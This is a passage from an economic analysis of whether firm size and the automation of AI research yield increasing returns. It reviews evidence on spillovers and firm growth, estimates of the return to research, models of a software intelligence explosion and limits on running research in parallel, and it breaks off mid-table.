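Replacing the simple method with merge sort cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 50, but further research can cut the guaranteed number by at most another 5 per cent. An estimate of β based on the earlier progress would not reflect this limit. An enterprise with a hundred times as many researchers as its rival would face the same limit.

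Larger enterprises can still gain from research on sorting, because the limit applies only to methods that compare items in pairs. A computer can sort whole numbers digit by digit without comparing them, and a faster chip makes every comparison quicker. A limit on one approach matters less to an enterprise that can move its researchers to another approach.

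## The view that knowledge spreads and size confers little

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that an enterprise uses only its own ideas. Suppose instead that every AI developer could immediately use every other developer's ideas. They would all have the same level of technology, whatever they spent on research, and a developer with twice the chips and workers would produce exactly twice as much. The industry would still have increasing returns, because a larger industry does more research and everyone uses the results. On this view, Romer was right about nonrival ideas, but the increasing returns come from the size of the industry or the economy rather than the size of its largest member.

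Ideas take time to spread, so a leader has some advantage. Suppose rivals learn each of the leader's ideas two years after the leader does. If the leader's technology improves by 10 per cent a year, it can't be more than 21 per cent better than theirs, even if the leader does a hundred times as much research. If it becomes twice as good every year, the same delay gives the leader up to a fourfold advantage. How well this view holds therefore depends on how quickly ideas spread compared with how quickly technology improves.

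### How ideas reach rivals

Researchers publish because they want credit for their discoveries, and anyone who takes out a patent has to describe the invention in public. Employees who move to another firm take what they know with them. A rival can also buy a product and reverse-engineer it. Even a rival that can't work out how a product was made learns that it can be made and that customers want it.

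Secrecy works best for inventions that customers never see. A drug company has to sell its new pill to anyone with a prescription, but it can keep visitors away from the machinery that makes it. Inventions can also be hard to copy because a written design leaves out much of what experienced staff know. This is one reason chipmakers learnt about three times as much from a chip of their own as from a rival's.

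Patents are a weaker barrier than one might expect. Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* describes a 1994 survey of 1,500 manufacturers' laboratories. Only 35 per cent of respondents thought patents were an effective way to profit from new products, and 23 per cent thought so for new processes.

Some of these barriers favour larger firms. In a more recent American survey, which Clancy and Dyèvre review in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, 69 per cent of firms with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important, against 24 per cent of firms with sales below $10 million. Large firms can also use higher pay to hire staff who bring ideas from other firms. Akcigit and Goldschlag compared similar inventors who changed jobs, and found that those who went to a large, established firm ended up earning 13 per cent more than those who went to a young one.

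### How much of the gain goes to others

A firm's research gives other firms ideas they can use, but it also takes customers from those that sell competing products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these two effects by measuring both how close firms are in technology and how close they are in the products they sell.

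They measured closeness in technology by comparing the types of patent each firm holds. On their scale from 0 to 1, a firm with half its patents in batteries and half in motors has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with patents only in batteries. They measured closeness in products the same way, using each firm's sales by industry. A boom in one technology could raise every firm's research and sales together, so they estimated the effect of research using changes in tax incentives that made it cheaper for some firms than for others.

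They found that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, using data on 1,985 American firms up to 2015. The table is based on their estimates.

| Effect of one more dollar of accumulated research | Output per year |
|---|---|
| New output at the firm that did the research | 3.5 cents |
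| Output that the firm takes from competitors | 10.1 cents |
| New output at other firms with similar technology | 54.2 cents |

The private return is the sum of the first two rows, 13.6 per cent. The social return is the sum of the first and third, 57.7 per cent, because output taken from a competitor adds nothing to the total. The corresponding estimates in 2013 were 20.7 and 55.0 per cent. Lucking and colleagues found that the social return was about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

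These estimates can also be expressed as returns to scale. If a firm accumulates one per cent more research, its output rises by 0.015 per cent. If other firms with similar technology accumulate one per cent more, its output rises by 0.231 per cent. Assuming constant returns to capital and labour, a firm that doubled everything, including its accumulated research, would produce about 2.02 times as much. If every firm did so, each would produce about 2.37 times as much. The second figure is close to the 2.48 calculated earlier from data on the whole economy, but a firm that expands alone gets almost none of the gain beyond doubling.

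This is the best quantitative evidence for the view that increasing returns accrue to the economy as a whole rather than to individual firms. The figure of 0.015 is probably too low, because company accounts measure research imprecisely and such errors tend to push estimates towards zero. The calculation of returns also assumes that all firms are the same size, so it doesn't show whether the largest ones keep more of the gain.

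The firms that benefit from a company's research may not be its competitors. If a phone maker's new battery helps a company that makes power tools, the phone maker keeps its lead over other phone makers. When a firm's competitors use different technology, their research reduces its market value. AI developers use similar technology and sell similar products, so a rival's research can both help and hurt them. With the estimates for the late 1980s and research totals typical of the sample, the gain and the loss roughly cancel for two firms that match exactly on the measures of technology and products. On those figures, a developer would neither gain nor lose much from a rival's research.

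### Whether large firms grow faster

If size gave firms a compounding advantage, large firms should grow faster than small ones. Gibrat's law, which Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931, is that a firm's percentage growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Klette and Griliches (2000), in *Empirical Patterns of Firm Growth and R&D Investment*, describe the law as roughly true.

In 2018 the top 1 per cent of American firms made about 80 per cent of all sales, according to Clancy and Dyèvre. Inequality among firms doesn't rule out Gibrat's law, because luck alone can produce a great deal of it. Suppose 1,024 firms start at the same size, and every ten years half the firms of each size double while the other half shrink by half. After a century, the largest 1 per cent (11 firms) would make about 38 per cent of all sales, although they never had better prospects than the rest. We therefore can't infer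 increasing returns from the existence of a few giant firms.

Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, tested Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, on 23,927 American firms that obtained patents between 1982 and 1997. The firms' employment grew by an average of about 7.5 per cent a year, but a firm with twice as many employees as another grew about 2.4 percentage points more slowly.

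Small firms' faster growth may be partly an illusion, because a firm that has an unusually bad year looks small and then seems to grow quickly as it recovers. Akcigit and Kerr also measured growth relative to the average of a firm's size before and after, which reduces this problem. Small firms that survived still grew faster, but there was no clear pattern when the data included firms that closed. Neither method suggests that large firms grow faster. That doesn't rule out increasing returns in the strict sense, which concern the level of output rather than its growth.

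### A model in which size makes no difference

Kortum and Klette (2002), in *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation*, explain these patterns with a model that they published in its final form in 2004. Economists usually call it the Klette–Kortum model. A firm is a collection of n products, each of which it makes better than anyone else. The number n also stands for the firm's stock of ideas. With S researchers, the firm makes new innovations at the rate

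Z = k S^a n^(1−a)

where k is a constant and a is between zero and one. The exponents add up to one, so a firm with twice the researchers and twice the stock of ideas makes twice as many innovations.

Each innovation improves a randomly chosen product, usually one that belongs to another firm, and the innovator takes over that product's market. Suppose that for each product a firm owns, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning another this year and a 12 per cent chance of losing that one. A firm with 100 products will on average win 10 and lose 12, shrinking by 2 per cent. A firm with one product also shrinks by 2 per cent on average, but it has a 12 per cent chance of going out of business. If it survives, it grows by about 11 per cent on average. This is why small firms that survive seem to grow quickly, even though small firms as a group have no advantage.

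Knowledge spreads freely in this model, so an innovator starts from the best existing version of a product without paying for the research behind it. In a standard version, an economy with more workers grows faster, yet no firm gains from being larger than another. Jones's objection to Romer can also be raised against this effect on growth, but the model shows that an economy can have increasing returns even if its firms don't.

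The model also accounts for the finding that research spending as a share of revenue is largely unrelated to firm size. But Kortum and Klette chose the exponents to add up to one, so the model shows only that the facts are consistent with size giving no advantage. In the model, each innovation improves a single product with a market of fixed size, so a firm can't use one idea across its whole range of products. An AI developer does use ideas this way when it trains one model for many purposes.

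### What larger firms invent

Akcigit and Kerr changed the model so that firms can improve the products they already sell or develop new ones and take over markets from others. Research on existing products grows in proportion to a firm's size. For new products, they estimated that the exponents on research and product range add up to about 0.9 rather than one, so a firm that doubles both makes only 86 per cent more of these innovations.

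The difference grows with firm size. To make major innovations at the same rate as a firm with one product, a firm at the 90th percentile of size has to spend 25 per cent more per product, and a firm at the 99th percentile 45 per cent more. In the estimated model, new firms account for about 26 per cent of economic growth, and existing firms entering new markets account for 55 per cent. Only 20 per cent comes from firms improving their own products, which is the work that grows in proportion to firm size.

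In their patent data, larger firms also had fewer patents per employee, and a slightly smaller share of their patents were among the most cited. But the comparison of patents per employee favours small firms, because it includes only firms with at least one patent in each five-year period. A single patent gives a firm with two employees half a patent per employee, but gives a firm with 10,000 employees almost none. Akcigit and Kerr allow for this when they fit their model, by selecting simulated firms in the same way. In 1982, John Bound and colleagues found that small firms got many more patents per dollar of research, but called their conclusion "highly tentative".

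Better evidence comes from studies that don't rely on patents. Clancy and Dyèvre describe research on consumer goods in which the largest firms introduced new products, relative to the number they already sold, at about half the rate of the smallest. After adjusting for how much customers valued the new features, the largest firms' rate was more than 80 per cent lower.

The evidence is less clear on whose ideas spread most. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that small firms' research benefits society less than large firms' research does, because small firms work in niches where few others can use the results. In the 2010 draft of their paper, Akcigit and Kerr concluded from patent citations that small firms and new entrants contribute relatively more to others' growth. Both findings could be right if a small firm's typical invention is more original but fewer firms work in fields close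 enough to use it.

### The reply that larger firms spread research over more output

Large firms spend about the same share of their sales on research as small ones, even though they seem to get less for each dollar. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, argue that we should expect this if size is an advantage.

Suppose two carmakers can choose from the same list of research projects, each costing $1 million. The first project saves $1 per car, the second saves 50 cents, the third saves 33 cents, and so on. Each firm funds projects until the next one would cost more than it saves.

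| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 2 million | 8 million |
| Projects worth doing | 2 | 8 |
| Research spending per car | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total saving per car | $1.50 | $2.72 |
| Average saving per car from each project | $0.75 | $0.34 |
| Saving per car after paying for research | $0.50 | $1.72 |

The larger firm goes further down the list of projects only because it can use each result on more cars. Its average project achieves less than half as much as the smaller firm's, but it ends up with lower costs. Low research productivity can therefore result from an advantage of size.

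This advantage disappears if the smaller firm can copy the results. It would save $2.72 per car without paying for any research, and would be better off than its larger rival. A smaller firm could also do the research and sell the results to others. Cohen and Klepper suggest in a companion paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (1996), that such sales are harder for improvements to a production process than for new products, so the return to process research depends more on a firm's current output.

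Clancy and Dyèvre report that larger firms put more of their research into processes, and patents and lists of new products probably miss much of that work. Studies of innovation by firm size may therefore understate what large firms achieve. Clancy and Dyèvre also describe an incentive that works against large firms. A firm that already sells a successful product gains less from inventing its replacement, because some of the new sales replace sales of the old product. They suggest that Google was slow to develop chatbots because these threatened its income from search advertising.

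Evidence from the pharmaceutical industry on whether size helps research is mixed. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, a study of research programmes at ten major drug companies, found no evidence of increasing returns to scale for either firms or programmes. But it found that programmes benefited from being part of a larger and more varied research effort, partly because firms with such efforts were better at absorbing knowledge from inside and outside. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) found that larger firms had lower development costs per approved drug. If large firms make better use of outside knowledge, they may keep an advantage even when knowledge spreads freely.

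#### Software and superstar firms

Economists use the term superstar firms for the few very productive companies that have taken a growing share of sales in many industries. Software is one possible reason for their success. A retailer that writes a program to manage its stock can use it in every new shop at little extra cost. Maarten De Ridder argues in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024) that such inputs raise a firm's fixed costs and lower its marginal costs. Firms that use them well can undercut others and discourage new firms from entering. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (2024), Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard found that larger French firms use information technology more intensively, so they gain more when it becomes cheaper.

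These papers give the best reason to doubt that the older evidence applies to AI, because a trained model is also an input that a firm can copy across its whole business. But the papers don't show that size itself causes the advantage. In De Ridder's account, some firms become large because they use software better than others do.

### Which findings depend on human firms

Several explanations for the weak performance of large firms concern people. Akcigit and Kerr mention that even the best manager can oversee only so many operations, that established organisations become rigid, and that managers cut research to meet short-term financial targets. An enterprise run largely by AI systems might avoid the limit on what a manager can oversee, though it would have its own coordination costs. It would still face pressure to cut research if it had shareholders who wanted quick profits.

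Large firms also pay more for similar inventors, which raises the cost of each invention. Akcigit and Goldschlag found that inventors who moved to large firms were paid more but applied for 6 per cent fewer patents than similar inventors who moved to young firms. An enterprise that runs copies of its own model pays for compute instead of salaries, so this disadvantage would largely disappear.

A large AI enterprise could be reluctant to replace a successful product, since that reluctance doesn't depend on having human staff. Cost spreading would also apply, and would probably matter more, because a developer can apply an improvement to every running copy of a model at once.

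The spillover estimates are the hardest to apply to AI enterprises. An enterprise doesn't lose copies of a model to competitors through staff turnover, but the engineers who work with them can leave, and rivals can study the model's output. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know how a discovery worked, and the enterprise might keep its ideas longer than the firms in these studies did.

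## Whether automated AI research can outrun its diminishing returns

In the examples so far, better technology didn't supply more researchers. A chipmaker that doubled the number of transistors on a chip still had to hire more people to find the next improvement. An AI developer may not have to, because if better software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, the developer doubles its research effort without buying chips or hiring anyone. The extra researchers can then improve the software again.

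People who accept the same evidence disagree about whether automated AI research can outrun its diminishing returns. Some expect progress to slow down because ideas get harder to find, as they have in research on crops and medicines. Others reply that research effort will grow too, and that progress will speed up if better software adds automated researchers faster than the problems get harder. They call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software while compute and the number of human researchers stay the same.

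### One doubling at a time

Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research, the developer's stock of chips never changes, and the AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work, so λ is one. Suppose also that in a year they do as much research as the developer had done in its whole history, doubling the total. The return to research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. The same chips can then run 2^r times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^r times as long as the first.

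If r is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and the second doubling also takes a year. If r is 1.2, there are 2.3 times as many researchers, and the second doubling takes about ten months. If r is 0.8, there are only 1.7 times as many researchers, and the second doubling takes nearly fourteen months.

| r | Researchers after the first doubling | Second doubling takes | Fifth takes | Tenth takes |
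|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.2 times as many | 19 months | 7 years | 74 years |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 14 months | 21 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | 6 months | 1 month | 1 day |

The first row uses the estimate of r for the whole economy. At that value, automated research would soon almost stop making progress.

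The same condition holds when λ isn't one. If research effort is compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software A, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is δ C^λ A^(λ−β). As software improves, this growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than one.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare a possible acceleration in AI progress to the acceleration in world population that Kremer studied. Since the start of the common era, successive doublings of population have taken 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They expect any acceleration in AI to end eventually, for example when the technology nears a physical limit.

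In the table's fourth row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about eight years. Ord shows that this requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. That is unlikely for AI, since training a leading model can take three months or more. If each cycle took at least a month, capability couldn't become infinite by any date, but it could still double in one cycle, quadruple in the next and grow sixteenfold in the one after. An r above one therefore means that progress speeds up while r stays above one, but we can't infer from it how far progress will go.

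### Early estimates of the return to research

Researchers first estimated r from the history of software, dividing the growth rate of a program's efficiency by that of the research effort behind it. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

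Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in 2025 and found values of r between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because compute for experiments is limited. In the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r at 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They had raised their estimate because better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it because compute is limited. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill judged it about 50 per cent likely that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate.

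Ho and Whitfill later estimated r at 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in about that range and nothing else held research back, full automation would raise the pace of AI progress to ten times today's within about 18 months.

Most of these central estimates are above one, but the ranges are wide and many include values below one. The estimates also apply to a stage developers haven't reached, in which AI systems do all the research.

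### Whether the loop sustains itself today

While people still do part of the research, better software adds less to research effort than it would under full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the loop into three steps and multiplies their strengths. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one.

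In the first step, research effort produces better algorithms, and r, the return to research, measures how strongly it does so. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same capability as a year earlier. Research staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The second step is from better algorithms to more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines results from many tests of AI models. Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

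The third step is from more capable models to more research effort. No good measurements of this effect exist, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be. With r at 1, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must also double research effort. In the continuous rates they use, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1/6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

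The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview thought AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become almost twelve times as productive.

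Even 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. But the effect of each point may have increased recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point has been growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

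#### Measured speed-ups

The table lists other evidence on how much AI helps with software and AI research, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trial with experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI made them slower |
| Survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8-fold |
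| Claude's research decisions compared with those of human researchers | Claude's better 50% of the time for 2025 models and 64% for Mythos Preview |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | Up from 1% to 26% |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding, first half of 2026 | Up 100-fold |

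None of these figures measures progress directly. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may not improve the next model eight times as quickly. Even if research had become eight times as productive over the same 16 points, the gain would be 13 per cent a point, still below the threshold. But AI is clearly doing a rapidly growing share of the work, and most of these figures predate the latest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains hadn't reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

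One experiment suggests the easy gains run out quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. If extra spending on AI researchers often brings so little, doubling their number will do much less than double research effort. But the result comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable model may find improvements this one missed.

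### Efficiency and capability

Many models of the software loop treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one very good researcher. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

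Efficiency isn't enough by itself, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't do. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about 6 times as productive as it would be with the human staff alone. This uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If no such substitution were possible, the limits would be 2 and 10 times.

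An explosion requires a return above one for both capability and efficiency, because the slower of the two determines what happens in the long run. If AI systems learn to do more tasks but become no more efficient, a developer has to spread the same compute across all of them.

Tadepalli calculates the return to research on AI efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to growing 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold each year.) The return is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the pace of progress.

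#### How Tadepalli estimates capability

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software and the rest to compute.

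Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that AI couldn't do before. Doubling total research therefore cuts the share of work that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, counting only the growth due to software. That raises the limit set by human labour elevenfold, which makes the return on capability 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22).

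The estimated return for capability seems to be well above the level an explosion requires, but this part of the estimate depends on little evidence. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last for months. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour reduces the return to about 1.4. Assuming that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another has almost the same effect. The two changes together reduce the return to about 0.5, which would prevent an explosion.

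To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Returns above one | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

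### Why the two calculations differ

The returns to research in the two papers are almost the same, at 1 and 1.07. The papers differ mainly in how much better software increases research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability. At 9 per cent a point, compounded, this raises research effort by just under 50 per cent, but effort would have to double to offset diminishing returns. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually does nearly all the research, and doubling efficiency then roughly doubles research effort, as long as capability isn't the obstacle.

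Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself with recent models, while Tadepalli asks whether it would as AI takes over more of the work. Both could be right, since the loop may be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough later.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for training models and testing ideas. Scarce compute for experiments could lower the return to research in either calculation. The model also assumes that people always have some tasks left to do, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency, which could make an explosion seem less likely than it is.

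Cunningham and colleagues' calculation measures capability with a single index, which can hide uneven progress. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI reduced the compute needed for the first stage to zero, total efficiency would only double, and progress would stall unless AI could also improve the second stage. Similarly, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI may cause short spurts of progress where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without a lasting acceleration.

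AI systems might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. An enterprise could then do AI research ever faster while the value of what it sells grew much more slowly.

### Feedback through other research and the economy

The discussion so far has treated compute as fixed, but AI could also help to design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds both kinds of feedback. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy funds more research. Growth accelerates if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

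Suppose that doubling software technology makes software improve 2^0.8 times as fast and chips 2^0.3 times as fast, and that doubling chip technology makes chips improve 2^0.8 times as fast and software 2^0.3 times as fast. If only one technology improved, its pace of improvement would rise by less than the technology itself, so its growth rate would fall. If both double, each improves 2^1.1 (about 2.14) times as fast, so their growth rates rise.

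In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other fields produced infinite growth within six years. Infinite growth can't literally happen, as Ord's argument shows, but the simulation suggests that a little automation elsewhere could make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak. Hard-to-automate tasks didn't change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough.

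Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill likewise expect the hardware loops to be stronger than the software loop. They put the return to research on chip technology at about 4, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Their rough estimate of the chance of acceleration rises from 50 per cent with software alone to 75 per cent with chip design included, and to 90 per cent if robots also build the chips. But the hardware loops are slower, because a developer can use new software almost immediately but may wait years for a new chip factory.

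A similar loop already operates within individual companies, which can use better AI models to bring in more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that their economic model can describe a single firm's revenue as well as a whole economy. This loop can speed up a company's progress even when software alone wouldn't, although the company has to keep buying compute.

### The measurement that would settle most

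In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The same number could reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. The table repeats their calculation with the published estimates they list and keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

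| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, from models released up to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

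A gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough for progress to accelerate by itself under the last estimate, but not under any of the others.

Part of the disagreement is about whether improvements depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefits grow with training compute. If a developer's compute stopped growing, its efficiency might therefore improve much more slowly than in the past. Tadepalli includes the 2.6-fold figure as one of four estimates of efficiency growth. Leaving it out would raise his estimate of the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26.

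Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible reply. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing quickly and they had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. We can't tell from past data how well this would work, because leading developers have never had to do it.

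Developers could provide much better evidence by reporting how much compute they need to reach the same result with old and new methods, at several scales. They would also have to report how fast their research effort is growing, including the compute they use to run AI researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that this compute is growing very quickly. If total research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 0.7, and a tenfold gain would imply about 1.4.

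## Whether a larger research effort can be used all at once

An AI developer that automates its research could soon have a hundred times as many researchers, but it may not make progress a hundred times as fast. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds no knowledge if it makes the same discoveries as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes this difference to nonrivalry, which raises the returns to using ideas but lowers the returns to producing them.

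### How much extra researchers add

Doubling research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1, 1.68 if it is 0.75 and 1.41 if it is 0.5. The value of λ matters more for larger increases. A hundredfold increase in effort makes progress 100 times as fast if λ is 1, 32 times if it is 0.75 and 10 times if it is 0.5.

One reason λ may be below one is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 ideas can be found, each takes one researcher a month to find, and every researcher picks one to work on at random.

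| Researchers | Different ideas found | Ideas found by twice as many researchers | λ over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 86.6 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In this example λ falls as the number of researchers rises. It also depends on how well they divide the work, because 100 researchers would find all 100 ideas if a manager gave each a different one.

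A low λ isn't necessarily a reason to prefer small enterprises. Suppose there are 100 ideas to find, and two rivals each have 50 researchers who find one idea apiece without duplicating their colleagues' work. If neither rival knows what the other is working on, they will find 75 different ideas between them on average, 25 of them twice. If they merged and divided up the work, they would find all 100.

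#### Why historical data don't reveal λ

We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, but not their separate values. For the whole economy, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6. In both cases, if research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold and then went on growing at its old rate, technology would eventually be about 4.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been. But progress would at first speed up 100-fold if λ were 1 and only 10-fold if it were 0.5.

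The values economists use therefore range from MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75 to Kremer's 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single measure of effort, so they can use the history of human research to predict the effect of AI. This works only if progress responds to extra AI researchers as it has to extra human researchers.

A race between teams of different sizes would give a cleaner estimate. If both start from the same technology and stop at the same result, they face equally hard problems, so β cancels out. The idea production function then gives

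T₁/T₂ = (R₂/R₁)^λ

where T₁ and T₂ are the times that the two teams take, and R₁ and R₂ are their research efforts.

SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on rented chips, has published a comparison of this kind. It used a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the changes that help. With 16 chips, the agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours with one experiment at a time. A ninefold speedup from 16 times the chips implies a λ of about 0.79. SkyPilot only simulated the 72-hour run, though. A single agent also planned every experiment, so the figure leaves out any time lost to coordinating many researchers.

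### A limit on working in parallel

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to treating λ as a constant. If λ stayed above zero no matter how large the effort, a developer with enough researchers could make technology advance as fast as it liked. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

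He proposes that effective research is the smaller of raw research effort and the effort that an enterprise can divide, coordinate and recombine. He calls the enterprise's methods for doing this its parallelization technology. If those methods can coordinate at most 10,000 automated researchers on a project, the enterprise gains nothing by assigning another 10,000 to it.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic raised a limit on the number of agents that could work together at once. Anthropic wanted a large team of agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine and set up a shared database where agents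 could claim tasks and log finished work. With these changes, 1,000 agents completed the proof.

Trammell expects AI research to run into limits, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and partly because researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work. Raising these limits also takes research, so the effect of automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. The table gives his three cases, assuming the return to research is high enough for progress to accelerate in the standard models.

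| Parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
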